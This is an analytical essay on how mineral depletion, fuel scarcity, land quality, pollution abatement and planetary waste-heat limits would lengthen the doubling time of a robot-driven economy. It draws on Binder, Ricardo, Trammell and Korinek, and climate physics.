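Copper has the most serious depletion problem of the metals that industry uses in bulk. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that doubling the capital stock means doubling the total amount mined. The table follows that rule and assumes no improvement in technology.

| Size of economy | Copper mined in total (million tonnes) | Grade of the next ore | Ore per tonne of copper (tonnes) | Mining capital per tonne |
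|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 200 | 1.0× |
| 2× | 1,600 | 0.37% | 270 | 1.4× |
| 5× | 4,000 | 0.25% | 400 | 2.0× |
| 10× | 8,000 | 0.15% | 670 | 3.3× |

The last row is less reliable than it looks. Binder writes only that the total would exceed 5,000 million tonnes at ten times today's economy, but his rule gives 8,000 million. That means 7,200 million tonnes of new copper, which is more than the 5,000 to 6,000 million at which he puts the world's copper resources, including undiscovered deposits. The grade of 0.15% is also below the 0.2% he gives as the practical limit for conventional milling and flotation. He acknowledges that smooth extrapolation probably fails around this point.

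The cost of extracting copper may jump when the ore grade falls below about 0.1%. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two different forms. Some of the copper in the Earth's crust forms distinct mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. Most of the remainder consists of single atoms inside ordinary silicate minerals. A plant has to destroy the rock chemically to extract them, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Little copper occurs between these two forms, a gap called *Skinner's mineralogical barrier*. The barrier doesn't affect iron, aluminium or other abundant metals.

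Aluminium limits how much copper scarcity matters. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those wound with copper. If copper became expensive enough, most electrical equipment could switch. The elasticity of substitution between copper and aluminium wiring is therefore probably well above one, and copper's share of costs would eventually fall as it ran short. The main drawback of switching is the electricity needed to smelt aluminium, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne.

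Some metals have worse substitutes. Strong magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, a rare earth that occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. To get enough of it, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in other material and throw most of that away. Binder estimates that the capital needed per tonne of dysprosium rises sevenfold when the economy is ten times its current size. Ferrite magnets avoid dysprosium but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. For nickel, the capital per tonne rises fourfold, although metal-rich nodules on the seabed in one region of the Pacific hold about twice as much nickel as all reserves on land. No company had mined them commercially by 2025.

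### From mining costs to doubling times

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much this slows growth by multiplying the capital needed for mining and recalculating the growth rate. The results at emergency utilisation, converted to doubling times in years, are as follows.

| Mining capital per unit of output | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | Oil and gas only | All mining and drilling |
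|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| 2× | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 5× | 0.89 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10× | 0.90 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 20× | 0.92 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Even if mines for the copper group needed 20 times as much capital, the doubling time would lengthen by only about two weeks. Binder estimates that realistic depletion of all metals and minerals over the first several doublings would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77. If that happens while the economy grows tenfold, the scale exponent is about −0.01. He considers the estimated drop too large because the model doesn't let manufacturers switch materials.

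Binder argues elsewhere that growth would barely slow even if mining became much more expensive, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. His table supports this for metals but not for fuel. Drilling for oil and gas uses so much capital that it accounts for most of the slowdown in the last column.

That column also shows why a single scale exponent fits depletion badly. If mining capital per tonne rose in proportion to the size of the economy, the exponent would be about −0.18 over the first doubling. It would be about −0.95 as mining capital per tonne went from 10 to 20 times today's level, because mining would by then take up most of the economy's capital.

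Depletion also depends on the economy's absolute size, not on how many times it has doubled. A robot economy that starts at a thousandth of today's industry needs ten doublings to match it, and over those doublings it uses about as much metal as people have already put to use. For most of that time, depletion would have almost no effect on growth. After ten more doublings, even metals that seem unlimited could run short. Binder calls iron unconstrained at any plausible scale, with more than 800 billion tonnes of ore against 2.5 billion mined each year. At a thousand times today's rate, that ore would last about four months. Machines could then turn to more ordinary rock, but his estimates stop at ten times today's economy and don't cover what that would require.

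### Oil and the switch to electricity

Oil runs short much sooner than metal because most of it is burned. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts past consumption at 1,572 billion barrels and the remaining recoverable oil at about 1,500 billion. Roughly a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today.

Binder estimates in his main text that oil reserves would largely run out by the time the economy has grown fourfold. In his appendix, he puts the limit at about twofold. The estimates may differ because they count different uses of oil. Three more copies of today's capital stock, at 500 billion barrels each, would use up the remaining 1,500 billion barrels and make the economy four times as large. The appendix also counts the oil burned in transport and industry during the build-out, which raises the total to between 700 and 1,000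 billion barrels per copy. The remaining oil would then last until the economy is 2.5 to 3 times its present size. Either way, the oil would last for only one or two doublings, and the last barrels would come from oil sands and Arctic fields at two or three times the cost of Middle Eastern oil.

Natural gas could support growth to about eight or ten times today's capital stock, and coal well beyond that, but Binder expects climate damage to force a switch to electricity first. He models this by removing fossil fuels from every industry and supplying one unit of electricity for every three units of fuel, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This raises electricity demand by 42%. In each run, a single source supplies the whole grid.

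| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas at 5× cost | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with 4-hour batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Solar with 4-hour batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 |

Binder, a leading proponent of the industrial explosion, accepts that running out of cheap fuel would lengthen the doubling time by more than half, and describes the result at today's production costs as "closer to two years than one". This may be optimistic for solar power, because the model assumes four hours of storage, which won't keep a factory running all night, and leaves out backup and extra transmission lines. On the other hand, the price of panels and batteries has fallen as production has grown, and the 2030 figures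 include only a modest further decline.

The summary table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* understates this slowdown. It doubles mining costs to represent both poorer ore and the replacement of fossil fuels, which gives a growth rate of 0.70, whereas the electrification runs give 0.45 to 0.50. Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years, which includes construction delays, is therefore too short for an economy that has stopped burning fossil fuels.

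Electrification limits the slowdown. An economy facing oil and gas at 20 times today's cost would switch to solar or nuclear power instead of accepting a three-year doubling time. If the switch takes two doublings, the scale exponent is between −0.3 and −0.4 during that period. Afterwards it returns to about zero as far as fuel is concerned, because sunlight doesn't deplete. A robot economy that ran on electricity from the start would grow more slowly from then on, but fuel depletion would not lengthen its doubling time.

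### Mines that take longer to open than robots take to double

The estimates so far assume that miners can expand as fast as everyone else. A commenter on Forethought's note doubted this. He wrote that, with established technology, it normally takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasible project, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. Unlike a robot factory, which a firm can put almost anywhere, a mine has to be where the minerals are. He added that interest rates would soar in a robot economy, which would make slow projects hard to finance.

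Tom Davidson, one of the note's authors, asked how much of the delay comes from bureaucracy, and how much faster the work would go with ten times the budget and robots running day and night. He also argued that the economy could double in less than three years despite a three-year wait for new mines. If the robot stock doubles every year, builders can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This would take a larger share of robot labour, but mines need much less capital than manufacturing.

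Davidson's arithmetic is sound for construction. Suppose the equipment for every metal and mineral mine sits idle for three years before the first ore comes out. In an economy growing at about 0.7 a year, that equipment could have multiplied about eightfold elsewhere in the meantime, so each mine effectively requires up to eight times as much capital. This figure already includes the effect of the high interest rates that worried the commenter. With Binder's figures for non-fuel mining, the delay lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.0. The doubling time then stays at 1.0, because every later generation of mines has the same delay.

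Exploration is harder to speed up by spending more. World copper reserves, the deposits that companies can already mine at a profit, are 980 million tonnes, enough to double the amount of copper in use once. A second doubling would need more copper than geologists have identified. If the search takes ten years and the economy doubles every year, prospectors must look for enough ore to supply an economy a thousand times larger than the one paying for the search. A robot economy that starts small would have about a decade to explore before it matched today's industry. But someone would have to pay for the search long before the ore was needed, when investing in more robots would earn 70% a year.

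The two also disagreed about what past prices imply. Davidson argued that raw materials have always become scarcer while people found new sources and learned to use less, so an extrapolation from history already includes both effects. He asked why anyone should assume that scarcity would outweigh these improvements this time. The commenter replied that he was not assuming this, and argued that opening new deposits takes much longer than the doubling times under discussion, even with existing methods.

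Copper gives a rough test. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and 0.5% today, so a tonne of copper now takes four times as much ore. Yet copper's price fell 29% between 1900 and 2015 in Jacks's long-run trend. If the price roughly followed mining costs, the cost of handling a tonne of ore fell by about four fifths, or 1.5% a year.

If that progress depends on calendar time, it would be almost useless in a robot economy. Over a doubling that takes a year, it would save 1.5%, while poorer ore would raise the capital needed per tonne of copper by 40%. If progress depends instead on how much people mine and build, it could keep up with depletion for a while. If the world economy doubled about every 25 years during the last century, mining costs per tonne of ore fell by about 31% per doubling. A fall of that size would offset the first doubling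 in the copper table but not the last, when the capital needed rises by 65%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. AI researchers could design better mills quickly, but they would still have to build and test them on real ore. Past booms also suggest that supply would be slow to catch up. Jacks finds that when a large country industrialises and mines can't keep up, prices stay above trend for years or even decades, and most of these cycles take 10 to 20 years to peak. The latest began in 1996, as China industrialised, when demand was growing much more slowly than it would in a robot economy. Kirchner's broad index was still lower in 2010 than in 1980, and he considers it remarkable that markets absorbed that shock so well, but they had more than a decade to do so.

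Davidson's extrapolation is therefore too optimistic about metal prices if the economy doubles every year. The error barely changes his doubling time, because metal mining uses so little of the economy's capital. Even if copper cost three times as much to mine and better technology offset none of the increase, a robot economy would still grow at nearly its original rate, provided that the new mines opened on time.

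## Land and the quality of sites

Mines, factories, ports and power plants all need land, and some sites are better than others. A good site doesn't run out as an ore deposit does. A dam in a deep gorge, for example, can generate power for a century. But the gorge has no room for a second dam, so to double its hydroelectric power, an economy has to build on a worse river or get more from the first dam.

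### Ricardo's theory of rent

The economist David Ricardo explained rent with three plots of farmland in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). The same amount of capital and labour yields 100 quarters of corn (a quarter was an old measure of grain) on the first plot, 90 on the second and 80 on the third. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once farmers need the second plot, a farmer does equally well by working it for free or by paying 10 quarters to work the first, so the first plot's landlord can charge 10. When farming spreads to the third plot, the rent rises to 20 quarters on the first plot and 10 on the second, and the third earns none.

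Farmers can also put more capital into the land they already work. In Ricardo's example, £1,000 produces 100 quarters on the first plot and a second £1,000 adds 85. That is more than the third plot would yield, so the farmer makes this investment before farming the third plot. Economists call moving to worse land the *extensive margin* and adding capital to the same land the *intensive margin*. The table lists Ricardo's figures in the order farmers would invest, assuming that only the first plot takes more than £1,000.

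| Investment | Where it goes | Extra corn (quarters) | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First £1,000 | Plot 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | Plot 2 | 90 | 95 |
| Third | Plot 1 again | 85 | 92 |
| Fourth | Plot 3 | 80 | 89 |
| Fifth | Plot 1 again | 75 | 86 |

After four investments, the harvest is 355 quarters. Competition holds the return on capital to 80 quarters per £1,000, or 320 in total, and landlords get the other 35, about 10% of the harvest. The marginal return of 80 is also about 10% below the average return of 89. Rent's share of output therefore measures how fast returns are falling at both margins together.

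Rent is a result of falling returns. Ricardo argues that corn would cost just as much if landlords gave up their rent, because someone would still have to farm the worst plot. Abolishing rent in a robot economy would therefore not speed up growth, unless landlords had been spending it on themselves instead of on new machines.

### Ports, dams, wind and sunlight

Ricardo applied his theory to a plot's location as well as its fertility, and the same reasoning applies to power plants. A *site supply curve* ranks the available sites by cost and shows the total they could produce at or below each cost. Suppose a unit of solar power needs $100 of equipment at a sunny site next to a robot district. The same unit needs $90 of panels and $30 of power lines in a desert further away, or $150 of panels at a cloudy site nearby. Developers would fill the nearby sunny site first, then the desert at $120,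 and then the cloudy site. The steeper the curve, the faster costs rise as the economy grows.

Dams have a steep supply curve because few rivers combine a large flow, a long drop and a narrow valley. Ports are similar, because once shipping has filled the deep natural harbours, builders have to dredge channels and construct breakwaters.

Wind sites also vary a lot, because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. A wind of 6 metres per second carries only 42% as much power as one of 8 metres per second. Larger rotors can recover some of the loss, but they need more material for each unit of power. Adding turbines to a site also brings diminishing returns, because each turbine slows the wind for those behind it.

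Sunlight varies less between sites. A hectare of the Sahara gets a little over twice as much sunlight in a year as a hectare of northern Germany. The difference is larger in practice because German panels produce several times as much in June as in December, so factories there would need either far more panels or a winter shutdown.

A rough calculation suggests that moving to less sunny sites would slow growth only modestly. Suppose panels make up a quarter of a robot economy's capital, and the economy moves from the best deserts to places with half as much sun while it grows 64-fold. It then needs twice as many panels per unit of power, which raises the capital needed per unit of output by 25% and cuts the growth rate by 20%. Over six doublings, that is a scale exponent of about −0.05. The initial switch from fossil fuels to solar power with batteries has a larger effect, cutting the growth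 rate from 0.79 to 0.45 per year in the runs of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. But an economy makes that switch only once, and later doublings need no more storage per unit of power unless the new sites have less reliable sunshine.

Factory sites probably vary least of all. A factory needs firm, fairly level ground and some water, which are common. Industrial land is valuable today mostly because of the suppliers, customers and roads around it, and a robot economy could build those in a new place. It could also put its factories beside the solar panels, so the distance between deserts and existing cities would matter less. Land for factories therefore matters less to the doubling time than land for power plants.

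### How a fixed factor slows growth

Trammell and Korinek represent land and other natural resources as a single fixed factor. In their model, once machines do all the work,

output = A × K^(1−e) × T^e

where K is the capital stock, T is the fixed quantity of land, A is the level of technology, and e is land's share of output. If owners reinvest a constant share of output, K's growth rate before wear is proportional to output divided by K. Dividing the formula by K leaves A × T^e × K^(−e). With A and T constant, the growth rate varies as K^(−e), so the scale exponent is −e.

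This is why the growth rate falls 3.4% with each doubling when the land share is 5%, as mentioned earlier. After ten doublings, the growth rate is 71% of its initial value and the doubling time is 1.4 times as long. An economy that first doubled in a year would then take about 17 months to double.

Wear makes the slowdown slightly worse, because machines keep wearing out at the same rate while each one adds less output. If each year reinvestment initially adds 80% to the capital stock and 10% of machines wear out, the growth rate falls from 0.70 to 0.47 over ten doublings, and the doubling time becomes 1.5 times as long. Growth would stop only after 60 doublings, by which time the economy would have reached many other limits.

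Modest technical progress can cancel the drag. If output from the same inputs rises by 3.5% with each doubling of the economy, the doubling time stays constant. But those improvements have to arrive as fast as the economy doubles. Trammell and Korinek show that the long-run growth rate equals the yearly rate of productivity growth divided by land's share. If productivity grows by 2% a year regardless of the economy's size, a 5% land share allows a long-run growth rate of 0.40 per year. An economy that at first doubled every year would slow until it doubled every 1.7 years, and then stay at that pace.

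All of this assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between land and machines. The table shows what happens at other values if land's share of output starts at 5%, technology is fixed and nothing wears out. Growth rates are given as percentages of the initial rate.

| Elasticity | After 1 doubling | After 5 | After 10 | Land's share after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 39% | 2% | 98% |
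| 0.8 | 96% | 77% | 43% | 23% |
| 1 | 97% | 84% | 71% | 5% |
| 2 | 97% | 92% | 91% | 0.2% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its initial level, however many machines the economy builds. With an elasticity of 2, the growth rate never falls below 90% of its starting value. Yet the four economies look almost the same after one doubling, so an observer could not tell from early growth which of them would stall.

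At every elasticity, the scale exponent is minus land's current share of output, so it matters whether that share is rising. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Eden and Kuruc showing that natural resources' share of income is below 5% and not rising noticeably. They infer that a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future.

The figure is reassuring about the first few doublings but is weak evidence about the tenth. It describes an economy of shops, offices and hospitals, whereas a robot economy would consist mostly of heavy industry and the power plants to run it. Today's rents also leave out resources that are still free. Ricardo pointed out that air and water earn no rent only because they are boundless, and that they would earn rent if they were scarce and varied in quality. Remote desert costs very little now, but if robots covered half of it with solar panels, the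 owners of the other half could charge for its use.

### How England came to depend less on land

Land was once a far more important input than it is now. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates how much it mattered in England between 1250 and 1870. Plagues, including the Black Death, halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose because each remaining worker had more land to work with. Wages fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. From the size of these swings, the paper estimates that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before industrialisation.

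By 1860 this figure had fallen to 0.29. The evidence is that rents rose only modestly after 1760, while the population and the capital stock grew very fast. If land had mattered as much as before, its growing scarcity would have raised rents sharply.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the change mainly to steam power. Most energy had previously come from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, which need land for fodder, food and trees. Energy use in England and Wales rose elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, and coal supplied 96% of the increase. Energy from animals, people and firewood rose by only 45%.

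Much of what looks like faster invention in the early nineteenth century may have been a shift away from land. In a model by Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity has to grow by 16% per decade in that period to match the data if land's importance is held constant, but only by 5% if land's importance can fall. They attribute much of the acceleration to this shift. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum post about the lessons for AI, goes further and argues that the shift would have been enough to cause the take-off by itself. Bouscasse and colleagues' figures also depend on how easily labour could replace land. In a simpler version of their model, land's share of output is 70% if the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is one, but 46% if it is 0.66.

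If machines could supply everything except land, England's earlier elasticity of output with respect to land, 0.54, would cut a robot economy's growth rate by 31% with each doubling. The 1860 elasticity, 0.29, would cut it by 18%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that automated research could keep growth accelerating if a 1% increase in everything that machines can make raised output by at least 0.68%. That estimate relies on past data about how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Output would rise by 0.71% with the 1860 elasticity but only 0.46% with the earlier one, so invention could offset the land constraint only in the 1860 case.

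England's escape from the limits of land took about a century. Energy use grew only eightfold between 1750 and 1850, or three doublings, while land's importance roughly halved. A robot economy that doubles every year could change its methods at a similar rate per doubling if the change depends on how much it builds rather than on how many years pass.

### Whether a robot economy could do the same

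Coal let England use energy that plants had collected over millions of years, instead of only what its fields and forests could collect each season. A robot economy that replaces fossil fuels with solar power again has to gather its energy over a large area, but panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, while crops and trees usually store 1% or less as fuel. This improvement can't be repeated, because even a perfect panel would produce only five times as much as today's, enough for a little over two doublings.

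Nuclear power comes closer to saving land the way coal did in England, because a reactor needs very little land for the energy it produces. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also finds slightly faster growth with nuclear power than with solar and batteries, so a robot economy that ran short of good solar sites could switch without slowing down, as long as uranium stayed cheap. Heat from the reactors would still count against the planet's energy ceiling.

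Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, the economy could expand about 67-fold, or six doublings, before it filled all the habitable land. They judge it unlikely that land or any other fixed input would prevent growth of 30% a year. However, much of the land not yet built up is farms and forests, and people will want to keep a lot of it. Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether growth can reach 30% a year at all, and an economy could grow at least that fast while its doubling time lengthened.

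A robot economy short of land could build upward, in deserts or at sea. Building upward works well for factories. Ten-storey plants fit ten times as much floor space on the same ground, enough for 3.3 doublings, although taller buildings need stronger frames and more lifts. It doesn't work for solar panels, because a second layer would sit in the shade of the first. Deserts are among the best places for solar power, and using them adds little expense beyond power lines and dust removal. The sea is a worse site, since floating panels need moorings and protection from salt and storms.

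Each of these remedies adds a fixed number of doublings, whatever the size of the economy. In Ricardo's farming example, better methods raise the yield of four investments from 340 quarters of corn to 440. Farmers can then abandon the least productive investment, which lowers rents until a larger population needs the extra corn. Ricardo expected the population to take a considerable time to grow that much. An economy that doubles every year would use up a 29% gain in four and a half months. Even the oceans, which cover more than twice the area of all dry land, would provide room for less than two more doublings.

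## Waste heat, pollution and what the environment can absorb

With nuclear power, a robot economy could grow without having to find good solar sites, but every reactor heats the planet, as coal and gas plants do. This heat is trivial at today's scale. However, it doubles whenever energy use doubles, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space.

### Why energy ends up as heat

According to *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), a typical coal plant releases two units of heat for each unit of electricity, and nuclear plants do no better. Using the electricity turns it into heat too. Tom Murphy, a physicist at UC San Diego, gave everyday examples in 2011 in replies to readers of his blog, Do the Math. A car stirs the air, and the swirls die away as warmth. A hammer leaves the nail hot. The exceptions are small, such as light beamed into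 space or the energy used to lift building materials, which becomes heat when the building is demolished. Better machines need less energy for each task, but the energy they do use still ends up as heat.

### From 20 terawatts to a hotter planet

The world uses 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). That is about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If energy use rose a hundredfold, which takes fewer than seven doublings, the waste heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre, roughly what doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would trap. The greenhouse gases that people have already added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024).

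Balbi and Lingam also give a formula for the warming, which comes to about 0.3 °C for each watt per square metre when the amount of heat is small. The table applies this formula to energy from nuclear or fossil fuels.

| Doublings from today's energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat (watts per square metre) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 2,600 | 5 | 1.5 |
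| 9 | 10,000 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 40 | 11 |
| 13 | 160,000 | 320 | 69 |

Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The formula leaves this out, so the true warming in the first few rows would probably be two or three times as large. Balbi and Lingam cite evidence that rapid warming of about 6 °C could collapse ecosystems worldwide. On these figures, warming would reach that level within nine doublings. A robot economy that started at a thousandth of today's energy use would need ten more doublings to reach the first row.

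Most published calculations assume much slower growth. Murphy chose 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten each century, and found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years. According to UC San Diego Today, he means this to show that past growth in energy use cannot continue indefinitely, not to predict what will happen. Balbi and Lingam tried growth of 1% to 3% a year and found that even at 1%, the planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years of the start of exponential growth. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) uses climate-model estimates of the extra heat that would set off a runaway greenhouse effect. At Murphy's growth rate, waste heat would reach that level in about 300 years.

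Faster growth brings the boiling date closer but hardly changes the number of doublings before it. In Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation, the time to boiling is about 10 divided by the annual growth rate, which gives a thousand years at 1%, 67 years at 15%, and about 14 years for an economy that doubles every year. They chose 15% because AI's electricity use has recently grown that fast. But they apply that rate to all the world's energy use, and AI accounts for only a tiny part of it, so 67 years is too short as a forecast for AI.

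### Why solar power is different

Solar panels use sunlight that would reach the Earth anyway. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) therefore counts solar power as adding no heat. This is a good approximation over dark surfaces but a poor one in a bright desert, because panels absorb light that the sand would have reflected back to space.

Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on pale sand, which reflects 30 and absorbs 70. A panel laid over the sand reflects 10 and absorbs 90, turning 20 of them into electricity. The electricity becomes heat wherever someone uses it, so all 90 units end up as heat, 20 more than the sand produced. The panel therefore adds one unit of heat for each unit of electricity, whereas a nuclear plant adds about three. On farmland that reflects only 15 units, the panel adds a quarter of a unit of heat per unit of electricity.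 On the open sea, which is darker than most panels, it adds none.

A robot economy could therefore use three times as much electricity from desert panels as from reactors for the same warming, which would allow 1.6 more doublings. Panels on dark ground would allow 3.6 more doublings than reactors.

### A hundred trillion robots

At 100 watts each, the hundred trillion humanoid robots in Forethought's estimate would use 10,000 terawatts, or 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Forethought treats this number of robots as the limit because it expects energy to run short before raw materials. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the limit is a billion times that, or thirty doublings away.

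Ten thousand terawatts is 500 times what the world uses now. If reactors supplied it as electricity, the total heat would be about 60 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by 16 °C even without the effect of water vapour. Solar power would add less heat but would need too much land. Murphy calculated that 20%-efficient panels covering all the land on Earth would produce only about 7,000 terawatts.

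Covering a quarter of the Earth's land with solar panels would give 1,750 terawatts. If all the covered land were pale desert, the panels would add 3.4 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

The 100-watt allowance is also too low, since it covers only the robot's own body. The world economy uses about 2,500 watts per person, and robots would need mines, smelters and factories too. At 2,500 watts per robot, 1,750 terawatts would support 700 billion robots, or nearly 90 for every person alive. That puts the limit 23 doublings away instead of 30.

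Forethought used the limit to estimate how short doubling times could get before robots ran out of energy. Cutting the limit by a factor of more than a hundred removes only seven doublings, so Forethought's argument largely holds. At the slow end of its range, where the growth rate doubles once every five doublings, a doubling time of one year would fall to about two weeks under the lower limit, instead of six days.

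### Rivers, air and mine waste

A river or valley can reach the limit of what it can absorb long before the planet does. A nuclear plant that supplies one gigawatt of electricity has to get rid of two gigawatts of heat. If it warms its cooling water by 10 °C, it needs about 48 cubic metres of river water per second. A river carrying 2,000 cubic metres per second, roughly the flow of the Rhine, could cool about 40 such plants before all its water was 10 °C warmer. If an economy started with one plant and the number of plants doubled each time the economy did, it would pass that limit during the sixth doubling.

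A robot economy short of cooling water could build cooling towers, which evaporate less than one cubic metre of water per second for each plant, though that water is lost to users downstream. It could also move to the coast or use dry cooling, which relies on fans and radiators and needs more machinery but no water. Dry cooling works almost anywhere, so cooling costs would stop rising once every new plant used it. Water shortages would therefore lengthen the doubling time only for a while.

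Waste from copper mines grows faster than the economy because the ore gets poorer. At the grades given earlier, doubling the amount of copper in use would leave roughly 200 billion tonnes of *tailings*, the wet ground rock left after a mill removes the metal. The next doubling would leave nearly three times as much. The first 200 billion tonnes would cover an area about the size of Luxembourg to a depth of 50 metres, so finding space wouldn't be difficult. The dams that hold tailings can fail, and safe storage costs money, but metal mining uses too little capital for this to slow growth much.

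Smoke builds up differently from carbon dioxide because rain and wind clear most of it within days or weeks. Its level therefore depends mainly on how much factories emit each week, and the air's capacity to clear it doesn't grow with the economy. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* similarly argues that the speed at which nature regenerates resources limits economic growth, even with recycling.

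Much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air for centuries, so its effect on the climate depends on total emissions over time. An economy that ran on coal would emit about as much in each doubling as in all its earlier doublings combined. Greenhouse gases already trap nearly 70 times as much heat as energy use releases directly, so energy use would have to double about six times to release as much heat as those gases trap now. An economy that kept burning fossil fuels would have a serious climate problem long before its waste heat mattered.

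### The rising cost of cleaning up

*Abatement* means preventing or cleaning up pollution, and the *marginal abatement cost* is the cost of removing one more tonne. It usually rises as the air or water gets cleaner. Suppose a smelter emits 1,000 tonnes of dust a year, and a $10 million filter catches 90% of the dust that passes through it. The first filter removes 900 tonnes a year, at about $11,000 per tonne of yearly emissions. A second filter behind it removes 90 of the remaining 100 tonnes, at about $111,000 each, and a third removes nine tonnes, at about $1.1 million each.

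If the valley's air can clear 100 tonnes of dust a year, one smelter needs one filter. Ten smelters need two filters each, and a hundred need three each. Each tenfold expansion, or about 3.3 doublings, adds another filter to every smelter. If the whole economy had to make a similar investment, and each extra filter raised the capital needed per unit of output by 2%, the scale exponent would be about −0.01. If each extra filter raised it by 20%, the exponent would be about −0.08.

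These small exponents assume that each added filter works as well as the one before it. In practice, later filters often do worse because the finest particles are the hardest to catch. The cost of the last steps can then rise much faster than in the example.

Carbon dioxide is one example of how much avoiding pollution can slow growth. In the solar runs of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, at 2030 costs, replacing fuel with solar panels lowers the growth rate by 0.11 per year, and adding four hours of batteries lowers it by a further 0.23. But an economy that emits no carbon dioxide still emits none when it doubles, so eliminating these emissions slows growth only during the switch.

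Abatement also slows growth when it uses up output, such as chemicals for cleaning smoke. An economy that always spends 10% of its output on abatement grows about 10% more slowly than one that spends nothing, but its doubling time stays constant. If the share rises from 2% to 10% over five doublings, the growth rate falls by about 1.7% with each doubling, and the exponent is −0.025.

### Reaching the ceiling

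Waste heat has almost no effect on growth until it is close to the limit. Suppose governments allow no more than 4 watts per square metre. Five doublings before the limit, the economy releases an eighth of a watt per square metre, and nobody has a reason to spend anything on the problem. One doubling before, it releases 2 watts. An economy that doubles every year would go from half a watt, an eighth of the limit, to the full 4 watts in three years, and its earlier growth would not show that it was about to stop.

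The economy might also overshoot what the environment can absorb, because the oceans take years to warm. The table shows the temperatures the planet would eventually reach. The economy could double several more times before thermometers showed the full effect of one year's energy use.

Once an economy releases as much heat as the environment can absorb, it can grow only as fast as it reduces the heat released per unit of output. Curtis and Lugauer find this in a growth model where heat damages production. If heat-saving technology improves more slowly than other technology, long-run growth falls to the pace of the heat-saving technology. This result doesn't depend on the model's dates, which are unreliable. The model predicts 1 to 2 °C of warming by 2100, whereas Balbi and Lingam's formula gives about 0.04 °C for energy use that grows by 1.5% a year. Abbot and Malani calculate that output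 per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If heat per unit of output fell at that rate, an economy that had been doubling every year would take 58 years to double again.

### Ways past the limits

Robots don't breathe and can work in places too hot for people, so their owners could ignore some environmental limits if people accepted the damage or had no power to prevent it. This would not prolong growth by much. Hein and Rudelle assume that economic growth stops when the planet is 7 °C warmer than before industrialisation. If greenhouse gases account for 2 °C, the remaining 5 °C allows about 400 times as much energy use as in 2017. Accepting 10 °C of total warming would raise this to 650 times, which is less than one extra doubling.

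To keep waste heat from rising, energy efficiency would have to improve as fast as the economy grew. Halving the energy needed per unit of output allows only one more doubling, which takes a robot economy a year. Engineers could also reflect sunlight with particles in the atmosphere or a shade in space. Offsetting 4 watts per square metre of waste heat would require blocking just under 2% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Six doublings later, the economy would release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun, so even blocking all sunlight could not offset it. A shade would also leave less light for solar panels.

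Abbot and Malani point out that people can shift their spending towards things that use fewer resources, such as televised entertainment. This could let an economy grow in dollar value with little extra energy, but it wouldn't help the stock of robots, mines and factories to double, since those need energy to build and run.

Moving heavy industry off the Earth would avoid the heat limit if the industry used its energy in space. Satellites that beamed solar power to the ground would still heat the planet. Factories in space would need their own mines, smelters and chip plants, or they could grow only as fast as rockets delivered supplies.

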